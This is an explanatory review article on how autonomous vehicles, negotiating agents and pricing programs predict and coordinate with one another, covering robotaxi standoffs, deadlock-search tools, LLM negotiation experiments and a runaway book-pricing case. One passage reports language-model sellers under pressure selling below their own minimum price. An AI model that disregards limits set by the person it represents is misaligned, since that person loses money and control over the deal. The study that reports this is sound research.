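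*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of prediction models developed by Waymo researchers. Each model takes 5 seconds of history and predicts the next 11 seconds. The input covers the position, heading, speed and size of nearby road users, the state of the traffic lights, and the shape of the road, represented as short line segments. The model predicts the movements of eight road users, which can include the self-driving car itself.

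The model predicts how road users will move much as a language model writes a sentence. At each time step, it picks a small movement for each road user from a fixed list, then uses those movements as input for the next step. The picks involve chance, so running the model many times produces many possible futures. Grouping similar futures gives a shorter list of likely paths.

The training data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Prediction errors fell smoothly as the researchers used more computing power for training. The models also drove better in closed-loop simulation, where the simulated car follows its own plan and its actions affect what happens next. This improvement was less expected, because earlier research had suggested that a model can match recordings closely and still drive badly.

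With the same amount of training compute, the best motion model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving models need relatively more data because unusual behaviour is rare in recordings. The paper describes research models rather than the software in Waymo's robotaxis, but their small size would suit a car's onboard computer.

### Separate, joint and conditional predictions

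Suppose cars A and B approach a junction where only one can pass at a time. In recordings, A goes first half the time and B goes first the other half. Our car can enter the junction only if both wait.

A model that predicts each road user separately gives each car a 0.5 chance of waiting. A planner that multiplies these figures gets a one in four chance that both wait and a one in four chance that they collide, though neither happens in the recordings. A model that predicts the cars jointly gives a 0.5 chance that A goes and B waits, a 0.5 chance of the reverse, and no chance of anything else, so our car doesn't plan for a gap that will never appear.

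Wayformer, a Waymo model from 2022, predicted several possible futures for each road user independently. The 2025 models follow the design of MotionLM, from 2023, which predicts road users together. Baniodeh and colleagues write the probability of a joint future as a product over time steps t and road users m:

P(future | S) = Π Π P(a(m, t) | all movements before t, S)

S is the scene so far, and a(m, t) is the movement of road user m at step t. Within a step, the model picks each movement independently, so A and B may both start to pull out. At the next step, each pick depends on what every road user has just done, so the model can have A or B brake.

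A planner also needs to predict how other drivers would react to its own car. Suppose that at a busy merge, drivers in the next lane leave a gap 80% of the time when the merging car edges towards them and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If one merging car in five edges over, gaps appear 24% of the time overall. A planner that relies on the 24% figure ignores the effect of its own car's moves, so it may wait for a gap that waiting makes unlikely. Conditional prediction gives a separate forecast for each move the car could make.

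A joint model can produce conditional predictions if engineers fix our car's movements in advance and let the model generate everyone else's. The results can still mislead, because recordings show which events occurred together but not what caused them. Drivers may edge over because the other car has already begun to slow down. The 80% figure would then overstate how often edging over makes a driver leave a gap, and a car that acted on it could force its way in front of a driver who did not mean to let it in.

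### When the other driver is also a robot

Baniodeh and colleagues used no autonomous or semi-autonomous miles, to keep the quality of the driving high. This makes sense for a model that also has to plan, since its developers want it to copy skilled people. But it leaves the model with less data for predicting other self-driving cars. Some of the vehicles around the safety drivers may have been robotaxis, but the recordings presumably show far more human drivers.

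When two human drivers have both stopped to let the other pass, they have ways of settling who goes first. Suppose that in recordings of such cases, the other driver moves within three seconds 90% of the time. If two robotaxis both use a model fitted to those recordings, each expects the other to go, so both keep waiting. The 90% forecast is wrong every time in this situation, even though it is well calibrated for human drivers.

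How much history the model receives also matters. If it receives only the last 5 seconds, then once two vehicles have stood still for that long, its input is almost the same after six seconds as after a minute. It will keep predicting that the other vehicle is about to move unless another part of the software tracks how long the standoff has lasted. A person would soon realise that the other vehicle wasn't moving as expected.

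The opposite mistake is also possible. If each robotaxi models the other as a human driver who will back off when it creeps forward, both creep forward until they stop nose to nose.

Developers can add recordings of other companies' robotaxis to their data, and many of these vehicles are easy to recognise by their shape. But the recordings will go out of date whenever a company updates its fleet, and recordings of two particular companies' vehicles meeting on a narrow street will remain rare for some time.

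### Bounds on behaviour, and practice with copies

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, avoids forecasting the most likely behaviour. It sets limits on what other road users may reasonably do, then keeps the car far enough away to avoid a crash within those limits. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

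d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c

Here v is our speed, w is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is our response time. The formula assumes the worst allowed case, in which our car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b, while the car ahead brakes at up to c. If both cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 26 metres.

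The calculation is the same whether a person or a robot drives the car ahead, so it doesn't depend on having the right training data, but it does depend on the limits it assumes. If the car ahead can brake harder than assumed, at 10 metres per second squared, our car needs a gap of 28.5 metres rather than 26. Setting every limit to the physical extreme would make the car safer but unable to merge in heavy traffic.

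Such limits also don't determine who goes first. Two vehicles stopped a few metres apart can keep that safe distance indefinitely. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*, illustrate this with two automated vehicles whose paths cross at a junction without signals. Each has a safety system that takes over when it detects danger. The takeovers prevent a collision, but then each vehicle waits for the other.

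Self-play is a different way to prepare self-driving cars for each other. Copies of one driving policy share simulated roads, earn rewards for reaching their destinations, and lose points for crashes. Fast simulators such as PufferDrive have been built to train driving agents by reinforcement learning. A policy trained through self-play has interacted with other automated vehicles from the start, including in standoffs that human drivers seldom get into.

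But copies can settle on private conventions, as they did in Hanabi. A short stop that means "you go first" to a copy may mean nothing to another company's car or to a person. Designers can counter this by rewarding the policy for driving like people, but the policy then depends partly on recordings again.

### Standoffs on real streets

In October 2026, a bystander in Austin, Texas, filmed a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab stuck on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The most detailed account is a user-uploaded post on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026). According to the post, the Waymo and the Zoox met head-on and the Cybercab got caught up with them. The person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab tried several times to back up and make room but could not end the standoff.

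Nobody has established the cause, and neither the three companies nor any major news outlet appears to have published an explanation. According to the post, the standoff happened because different companies' vehicles have no way to negotiate who goes first. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), a blog post with a video of what appears to be the same standoff, suggests that robotaxis trained to handle erratic people are now meeting robots that are erratic in a different way. Both explanations are plausible, but neither post cites any data from the vehicles. The standoff could also have happened because one vehicle failed to detect the space behind it or was waiting for help from a remote operator.

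The November standoff between a Cybercab and two Waymos, also in Austin, was a separate event, and it may have started with a driving error rather than with vehicles misjudging which of them would go first. Alvarez reports that Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab, said one Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and ended up facing the Cybercab, while the other Waymo came up behind.

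Vehicles from the same company also block each other. Miami New Times reported on a 21-second video from Miami Beach that showed two Waymos apparently locked in a standoff at an intersection while traffic built up behind them. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun et al., 2026) cites reports of similar standoffs at narrow intersections and in parking lots, and attributes them to the tie that identical agents face in a symmetric position.

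That may be what happened in some of these cases, but real streets are seldom perfectly symmetric. One vehicle is usually closer to a gap or has arrived earlier, so the same program can choose different actions for each. A widely shared San Francisco case from December 2025 also had a more ordinary explanation. Waymo told the local television station KTVU that two of its vehicles had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street (*Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*). A third Waymo could not get past them.

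### Searching a simulator for deadlocks

Videos show that robotaxis can get stuck, but they are a poor way to find out the conditions that cause it. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches a driving simulator for deadlocks. All the automated vehicles in a scene run the same driving system.

The program first needs to distinguish a deadlock from an ordinary stop without access to the vehicles' intentions. It does this by drawing a wait-for graph, in which an arrow from vehicle A to vehicle B means that A is waiting for B. The program draws the arrow if two conditions hold:

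- A's speed has stayed close to zero, for example below 0.01 metres per second, for a minimum time.
- The path that A seemed to intend before it stopped overlaps in space and time with B's predicted path.

The program estimates both paths with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. It has to use A's movement from before the stop, because measurements taken while A is stationary wouldn't show where it was heading.

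Cars are deadlocked if they are waiting for each other in a cycle. Two cars form a cycle if A is going straight, B is turning left across its path, and each has stopped for the other. Cycles can also be longer, such as A waiting for B, B for C, and C for A. A car at the back of a queue doesn't create a cycle, because it waits for the car in front but no car in front waits for it.

Few possible scenes lead to a deadlock, so the program searches for one by gradually modifying an existing scene. It changes some of the vehicles' routes or starting times and runs the new version. If no deadlock occurs, it calculates how close the vehicles came to competing for the same stretch of road at the same time. If they came closer than in the original scene, the program keeps the new version and modifies it further.

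Cheng and colleagues tested two driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Roach uses a learned model to turn information about its surroundings directly into driving commands, while OpenCDA has separate modules and lets vehicles communicate. Their search found 188.2 deadlock scenes, compared with 58.8 for the better of two existing approaches, one of which generated scenes at random. These figures are presumably averages over repeated runs.

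These figures measure how well the program searches for deadlocks, not how often they happen in traffic, because the program deliberately creates the conditions for them. Both driving systems are research software, and every vehicle in a scene runs the same system, so the test resembles self-play. A system that passes could still get stuck when it meets another company's vehicle, as may have happened in Austin.

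Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, presented 17 studies of driving-system testing, including Cheng and colleagues' program, to 21 practitioners at one car company. In workshop feedback, practitioners considered deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority, though they thought Cheng and colleagues' method might become more relevant where many automated vehicles operate together. They did not score deadlock scenes against collision scenes.

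Their view is reasonable for a company that wants to prevent injuries first, but less convincing for a robotaxi operator, whose stranded vehicle has no driver to take over. A man in San Francisco's South of Market neighbourhood told KTVU that people there could get stuck behind Waymos for 10 to 15 minutes, even in an emergency.

### Keeping both options open

Qi and colleagues propose a way for vehicles to settle who does what while moving. They explain it with two robots that start side by side in a middle zone, with a charging bay on each side. Each bay holds one robot. Either robot can take either bay as long as the other takes the remaining one, so there are two acceptable outcomes.

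If each robot picks a bay in advance, both may pick the same one, and two identical deterministic robots always will. Qi and colleagues therefore have each robot keep a list of all the acceptable joint actions and wait to choose until the other's behaviour favours one of them.

Each robot holds an "opinion", a number that represents how strongly it leans towards an option. Say that −1 means the left bay, 1 means the right bay, and 0 means undecided. A simplified pair of equations shows how two opinions, x and y, can push each other apart:

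dx/dt = −x + u tanh(x − y)

dy/dt = −y + u tanh(y − x)

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. The first term pulls a robot back towards being undecided, and the second pushes it away from the other robot's choice. The number u is the robots' attention to the decision.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between the opinions, D = x − y, changes at the rate −D + 2u tanh(D), which is about (2u − 1)D when the gap is small. If u is below 0.5, the gap closes and both robots stay undecided, but if u is above 0.5, even a tiny gap grows. With u = 1, a gap of 0.02 doubles about every 0.7 units of time, until one opinion settles near 0.96 and the other near −0.96. Mathematicians call this switch from one stable state to two a pitchfork bifurcation.

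The same equations help when the other robot has already committed to a choice. If it has chosen the right bay, so that y stays at 1, our robot's opinion moves to about −0.96, even if our robot initially favoured the right.

In this simplified version, a perfect tie stays a tie because a gap of zero cannot grow. Two identical robots need a small initial difference, such as sensor noise or a slightly different position, which the equations then amplify. Choosing a bay at random could also break a tie, but two robots that each toss a coin once will pick the same bay half the time. Robots that use opinions keep adjusting to each other until they have separated.

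Qi and colleagues prove that their full method succeeds under certain conditions, and in three case studies it coordinated with every cooperative partner. The other agent must be willing to complete one of the acceptable joint actions, so the method doesn't work against an agent that is trying to block the way. Both agents must also count the same joint actions as acceptable. If one company's cars never reverse and another's rely on the other vehicle to reverse, they have no shared set of acceptable actions to choose from. The proof covers two agents, so it would not apply to the three vehicles in Austin.

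The other agent's movements also have to reveal its leaning while our agent can still change course. The software's opinion estimator infers that leaning from what our agent observes, so the method still models the other agent, though much more simply than by forecasting its path for the next 11 seconds. If a robotaxi pauses for a pedestrian and the estimator mistakes the pause for a decision to yield, it can still push our car towards the wrong choice.

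### Messages and priority rules

If both vehicles follow a fixed rule, such as giving way to traffic from the right, they avoid much of the guessing about what the other will do. Qi and colleagues object that two identical vehicles may both claim priority.

That objection applies only to badly chosen rules. The rule "I go first" gives both vehicles the same role, but "whoever reaches the narrow part first goes first" usually gives them different ones. But each vehicle measures the arrival times with its own sensors, so when the times are nearly equal, each may conclude that it arrived first, or each that it arrived second. Opinion-guided vehicles would be most useful in these close cases, because they can correct an initial clash by watching each other.

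Vehicles could also settle the close cases by exchanging messages. The engineering organisation SAE distinguishes four classes of cooperation, in which vehicles share their current state, share what they intend to do, negotiate an agreement, or follow instructions from an authorised party, such as a roadside unit. Two vehicles that share their intentions may both announce "I'm waiting", and they then need a procedure for deciding which goes first.

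In COSAFE, each participating vehicle sends a roadside unit a description of its surroundings, its current position and speed, and its planned path. The unit adds observations from its own sensors, predicts everyone's movements for the next three seconds, and checks for collisions, missed stop signals, stalled vehicles and deadlocks. It detects deadlocks with a wait-for graph, much as Cheng and colleagues' program does.

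When the unit finds a conflict between two vehicles, it gives priority to the one whose path would enter the shared stretch of road first. It sends replacement paths only to the vehicles it classifies as unsafe. The unit stores its decision about who yields so that the vehicles don't swap roles from one moment to the next. If it cannot find a compatible set of paths, the vehicles brake.

Wang and colleagues tried this with seven driving systems in simulated traffic, on 46 routes with two to eight automated vehicles each. On average, the roadside unit raised the driving score by 70% and reduced safety violations by 88%. It also worked when vehicles with different driving systems shared the road, a test that Cheng and colleagues' search did not include. These averages cover several kinds of hazard, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from preventing deadlocks.

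A roadside unit can choose between two identical vehicles without waiting for a chance difference between them, and it can coordinate more than two. But it needs equipment where vehicles get stuck, a common data format, and companies that will let an outsider override their cars. Delays and lost messages can also disrupt it. A vehicle that meets an unconnected robotaxi on a residential street gets no such help, and neither method can direct a human driver who joins the queue behind.

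## How negotiating agents estimate what the other side wants

A self-driving car mostly needs to predict where another vehicle will go, but an agent that negotiates a contract also benefits from knowing what its counterpart wants. If a supplier cares little about something the agent's user needs badly, a trade can leave both better off, but the two sides may miss it unless at least one has some idea of what the other values.

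### Issues, weights and offers

Researchers in automated negotiation usually describe a contract as a list of issues, such as delivery time and warranty, each with several options. Each side scores a contract x with a utility function:

U(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + …

Here v₁(x₁) is how much that side likes the option chosen for issue 1, from 0 to 1, and w₁ is the weight of that issue. The weights add up to 1. Each side knows its own function but sees only the other's offers. It can try to estimate the other's weights and values from those offers.

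Suppose our agent is buying a machine and the price is settled. Delivery can take one to five weeks, and the warranty can last one, two or three years. Our user wants fast delivery and a long warranty, and weights delivery at 0.75 and the warranty at 0.25. The supplier wants the opposite on both issues, and our agent doesn't know that it weights delivery at 0.25 and the warranty at 0.75. On each issue, the value of an option to either side falls evenly from 1 for that side's best option to 0 for its worst.

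The supplier first offers delivery in five weeks with a one-year warranty. It then offers four weeks and later three, but keeps the warranty at one year.

A frequency method estimates a negotiator's preferences by counting how often options recur in its offers. It assumes that negotiators open with what they like best, keep asking for the options they like, and give way first on the issues that matter least to them. A simple version for two issues starts each with a weight of 0.5 and adds 0.2 whenever an issue's option is unchanged from the previous offer. If three offers keep the same warranty but change the delivery terms each time, the warranty's weight rises to 0.9 and delivery's stays at 0.5. Dividing by the sum gives 0.64 for the warranty and 0.36 for delivery. These estimates are rough, but they put the issues in the right order.

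Our agent can now pick, from the contracts its user likes, the one the supplier will probably like best. Only four contracts are worth at least 0.75 to our user. The table compares them with a compromise that meets halfway on both issues.

| Delivery | Warranty | Value to our user | Estimated value to supplier | True value to supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3 years | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
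| 1 week | 2 years | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 2 weeks | 3 years | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1 week | 1 year | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 3 weeks (compromise) | 2 years | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The agent offers delivery in one week with a one-year warranty. Both sides get 0.75 from this trade, compared with 0.5 from the compromise.

A Bayesian method treats each possible set of weights as a type and updates its probability after every offer. The agent also has to assume how quickly the supplier concedes. Suppose it considers two types, one with a weight of 0.75 on the warranty and the other with 0.75 on delivery, and gives them equal prior probabilities. It expects each offer to be worth about 0.05 less to the supplier than the last, with normally distributed deviations (standard deviation 0.1). For the warranty type, the three offers are worth 1, 0.94 and 0.88, close to the expected 1, 0.95 and 0.90.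 For the delivery type, they are worth 1, 0.81 and 0.63. The posterior probability of the warranty type is therefore about 99%.

The estimate depends heavily on how quickly the agent assumes the supplier will concede. If the agent had expected the supplier to give up 0.2 with each offer, it would have been about 99% sure of the delivery type after the same three offers.

A clever supplier can make both methods give wrong estimates. It might hold firm on an issue it doesn't care about, so it can later demand something in return for conceding. It might also concede on delivery early because it has guessed that our user wants fast delivery. The supplier could announce its priorities, but it may fear that our agent would use them against it.

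### Predicting a hidden language-model agent

Language-model negotiators send messages along with their offers, and their behaviour may depend on prompts, rules and code that outsiders never see. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests whether an observer can predict such an agent's next decision from a few of its earlier games, without first estimating its preferences.

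The agents were 91 entries in a university hackathon in December 2025. All ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, but the student teams had given them different prompts, control programs and fallback rules. In one of the two games, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and delay can reduce what they receive. In the other, a buyer and a seller haggle over a single item. The researchers tried to predict whether an agent would accept the current offer and, separately, what it would offer next.

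Shapira and colleagues predict an agent's decisions from a table, rather than using the obvious method of showing a large language model the agent's earlier games and asking what it will do. Each row represents one decision and contains the state of the game, the offers so far, a numerical summary of the dialogue and a marker for the agent's identity. It also includes information from a small language model, called the Observer, which reads the public record of the game with a prompt about the coming decision. The researchers discard the Observer's answer and keep its hidden state, the numbers inside the network as it processes the text. TabPFN, a model designed for tables, receives up to 3,000 decisions by 13 other language models, along with the target agent's own earlier decisions, and predicts the agent's decision without any retraining.

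The table below shows how well each method predicted acceptance after 16 earlier games. The measure, called AUC, is the chance that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen accepted offer than to a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing at random gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | Dividing money | Haggling over an item |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash directly | 0.77 | 0.79 |
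| Table without the Observer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Table with the best Observer | 0.83 | 0.85 |

An agent's own record helped more in the money game than in the haggling game. In the money game, the Observer method scored 0.67 with no earlier games and 0.83 with 16. In the haggling game, it already scored 0.81 without any, because most of its accuracy came from how language-model agents in general respond to an offer and relatively little from the individual agent's record. Removing the identity marker also lowered the score more in the money game (by about 0.05) than in the haggling game (by about 0.01).

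The Observer also helped predict the size of the next offer in the money game. For a $10,000 split, the typical error was $473 with the Observer and $552 without it. In the haggling game it made no clear difference, because the earlier offers already predicted the next one well. Gemini predicted amounts poorly when asked directly, and in the money game its forecasts were worse than always guessing the average offer.

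These results suggest that an opaque agent can be fairly predictable after a handful of games. But AUC measures only whether a method ranks offers correctly. An agent deciding whether to hold out for another $200 needs calibrated probabilities, and a method can rank offers perfectly while giving poor probabilities. All the test agents also ran on closely related models. The predictor never negotiated, so the study doesn't show whether better predictions would have earned it more money.

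### Knowing preferences without profiting from them

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested whether it helps agents to be told what the other side wants. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, model, colour and warranty. Both agents ran on the open model Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. For each negotiation, they randomly drew the weights each side placed on the terms. In some conditions, an agent's prompt listed the other side's priorities, ranked as critical, important or flexible.

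The table shows each side's average utility from completed deals in the Qwen3 experiments, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible deal) to 1 (the ideal deal). Each condition had 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
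| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better in completed deals and the seller did not. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is probably not due to chance, but the seller's loss of 0.044 could be. If failed negotiations count as zero, the buyer's average barely changes, from 0.57 to 0.56, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

The informed agents had taken in the list. The researchers used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the counterpart from its written reasoning, then compared them with the counterpart's five most important preferences. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of an informed buyer's stated beliefs were correct. Because informed agents could get these beliefs from their prompts, this score doesn't show that they could have inferred them. Agents without the list also did better than chance, which is better evidence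 of inference.

Sellers tended to offer what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to hold back what they believed the seller wanted. On turns when an agent in either role moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, it usually gained nothing on its own top priorities or lost ground on them. When the two sides wanted different options on issues such as the car's model or interior, buyers got their choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as those who did not, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

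The informed sellers did not do well in the final deal either, so the turn-by-turn measure was probably not missing concessions that earned them something later. The final price also depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much each side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem by requiring agents to write a trade plan before each offer. The plan had to name something to concede, something to demand in return, and a complete package. When both agents knew each other's priorities, the plans raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%, and the completed deals were no more efficient. One agent's sensible package often clashed with the other's.

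Knowing preferences helped the agents find better deals together, even though it gave the informed side no advantage. When both agents had lists, the average distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient deal, in which neither side can do better without the other doing worse, fell from 0.084 to 0.053. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may use this information better.

### Testing moves against an imitation

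A trade plan sets out an exchange but not how the counterpart is likely to respond. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks the likely response by testing each possible move against an imitation of its counterpart.

The method is for agents that negotiate with each other repeatedly. Liu and colleagues first tested whether a language model improves just by seeing the record of its earlier negotiations. They had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash play 20 rounds of a game in which a buyer and a seller haggle over an item, and tried every pairing of seven prompts, such as "cunning", "fully rational" and "tit-for-tat". In most pairings, an agent earned about as much in the last five rounds as in the first five. No prompt was best against all the others, so an agent could not do well just by picking the right style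 in advance.

Their solution adapts fictitious play, which counts a player's past moves to predict the next one. Counting doesn't work for free text, since a counterpart rarely sends the same message twice. Instead, the agent gives a second language model the record of past negotiations and tells it to summarise the counterpart's habits and then play its part. At each turn, the agent proceeds as follows:

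1. It brainstorms several strategies and writes a possible reply for each one.
2. It simulates the rest of the negotiation after each reply, with the second model playing the counterpart.
3. It sends the reply that led to the highest simulated reward.

Suppose a seller is choosing among three prices for an item that cost $40. In the simulations, the imitated buyer accepts $70 half the time, $60 nine times in ten, and $55 every time. The expected profits are $15, $18 and $15, so the seller asks for $60. But if the real buyer would accept $70 eight times in ten, asking for $70 would earn $24 on average. A seller that never tries $70 may not discover this.

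Liu and colleagues encourage such experiments by instructing the imitation to be optimistic. If the record doesn't show how the counterpart would respond, the imitation leans towards a response that favours the agent. The agent is then more likely to ask for $70 and find out, although it may lose some deals.

In games with a short list of possible moves, fictitious play with added random noise limits an agent's regret, which is the difference between what the agent earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the same sequence of opposing moves. Total expected regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, even if the opponent keeps changing its policy, so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound on average regret per round. This guarantee doesn't carry over to the language-model version, which relies on an imperfect imitation and considers only a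 few replies.

Even without the guarantee, the method significantly outperformed the alternatives over repeated negotiations, both in the haggling game and in a second game where agents trade resources they value differently. It required no changes to the language model's weights, but simulating whole conversations for every reply takes a lot of computation.

Simulation partly solves the problem that Cosentino and colleagues found. They concluded that agents need better models of how a partner will respond and should search through sequences of offers, and simulation provides both. In the car negotiation, a seller could use it to discover that giving the buyer the preferred interior for nothing leads to a worse result than asking for a higher price in return. As in the car negotiation, both sides in the resource game gain by giving up what they value less.

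But an agent needs several earlier negotiations with the same counterpart to imitate it well, and the agents in the car experiment met only once. The games were also simpler than a ten-term contract, where a handful of replies covers a much smaller share of the possible packages. A direct test would be to let the informed sellers in the car experiment simulate their counterparts and measure whether the sellers' own utility rises. In a single negotiation, a seller might start with an imitation based on the listed priorities and on records of similar agents, as Shapira and colleagues' predictor did, but neither study tested that combination.

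### Fifteen thousand negotiations

Large tournaments show which agents get good deals, but not always why. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings. The buyer had a private maximum price, and the seller had a private minimum. In 400 of the listings, the buyer's maximum was higher than the seller's minimum, so a deal could benefit both.

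The surplus is the difference between the two sides' limits. If a buyer can pay up to $100 and the seller needs at least $60, they have $40 to divide, and a price of $90 gives the seller 75% of it. The table shows each model's average share of the surplus, both in completed deals and when failed negotiations count as zero.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | As buyer, counting failures | As seller, counting failures |
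|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers usually did better than buyers, partly because the rules had them name the first price. OpenAI's o3 made the most of this by opening at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller and closed 95.6% of its sales. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it got the fewest deals and the smallest share.

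Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's selling strategy as price discrimination, in which a seller uses a series of offers to find out how much each buyer will pay. For example, o3 kept 88.4% of the surplus when it sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% when it sold to a copy of itself. This fits their interpretation but doesn't show that o3 had a good model of either buyer. A seller that always started high and lowered its price on a fixed schedule would also get more from a buyer that gave in sooner. The tournament measured prices, concessions and deals, but it didn't measure what the agents believed about each other.

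The study showed that pressure can make an agent disregard its own limit. In the 200 listings where no price could suit both sides, the right outcome was no deal. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold for less than its minimum in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. o3 never did this when selling to another copy of itself.

The researchers also trained two smaller models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to negotiate. Imitating records of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then raised the deal rate again but reversed some of the gains in surplus. Part of the problem was that the reward did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal. Training against one fixed opponent also does little to teach a model to tell different counterparts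 apart.

### Agents trading for real people

In tournaments, researchers tell each agent exactly what its side wants, but an agent that works for a real person has to find this out. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and then the agents traded without further human input. In the run that determined who got what, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

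Anthropic also ran the market three more times to compare models. In two of the four runs, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the more capable Opus 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person. For the same item, they got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants with the weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, average ratings for the two models' deals were 4.06 and 4.05.

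The participants' bargaining instructions mattered much less. People who told their agents to negotiate aggressively did not pay less when buying. Their items sold for about $6 more, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for that, the effect was not statistically significant.

Opus may have done better because it read its counterparts more accurately, but the experiment did not test this. Another possible explanation is that Opus asked for more at the start, which an agent can do without knowing anything about the buyer. In one case, an Opus agent initially asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several agents bid, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same stone and accepted $35. A higher opening price also went with a higher final price in the car negotiation and the tournament.

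Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) then studied a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Anthropic later re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

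This time, Anthropic also measured how well the agents predicted their own users' preferences. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the participant's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though guessing would get 50% right on average. Of the 45 possible pairs, an agent typically got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by chance.

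Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their users. The ranking test measured how accurately each agent modeled the person it represented, not how accurately it modeled the agents it traded with. In this market, a longer conversation with the user might therefore have helped more than better predictions of other agents.

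The machine purchase shows how much harm such a gap can do. Suppose our agent has estimated the supplier's weights perfectly but has reversed its own user's weights. If the supplier offers delivery in one week with a one-year warranty, the agent will value the deal at 0.25 and may turn it down, although it is worth 0.75 to the user. The agent would prefer delivery in five weeks with a three-year warranty, which would be worth only 0.25 to each side.

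## Pricing and trading agents that learn without a model of their rivals

A program that sets prices for an online shop may have many rivals and never exchange a message with any of them, whereas a negotiating agent usually has one counterpart and a reason to work out what it wants. Pricing programs often don't forecast what a rival will do next. They treat other sellers as part of the market, like the season or the day of the week. This works well enough while the other sellers keep their prices steady, but it can go wrong when those sellers also use programs that react or learn.

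### Two booksellers and a book about flies

In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept checking the page until he had worked out the two sellers' pricing rules, as he recounted in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

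Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

so they rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. When the lab first looked, bordeebook's copy cost about $2.2 million. Ten rounds later, on 18 April, it reached $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. A climb that began at $134.97 would have taken about 51 rounds, or seven weeks.

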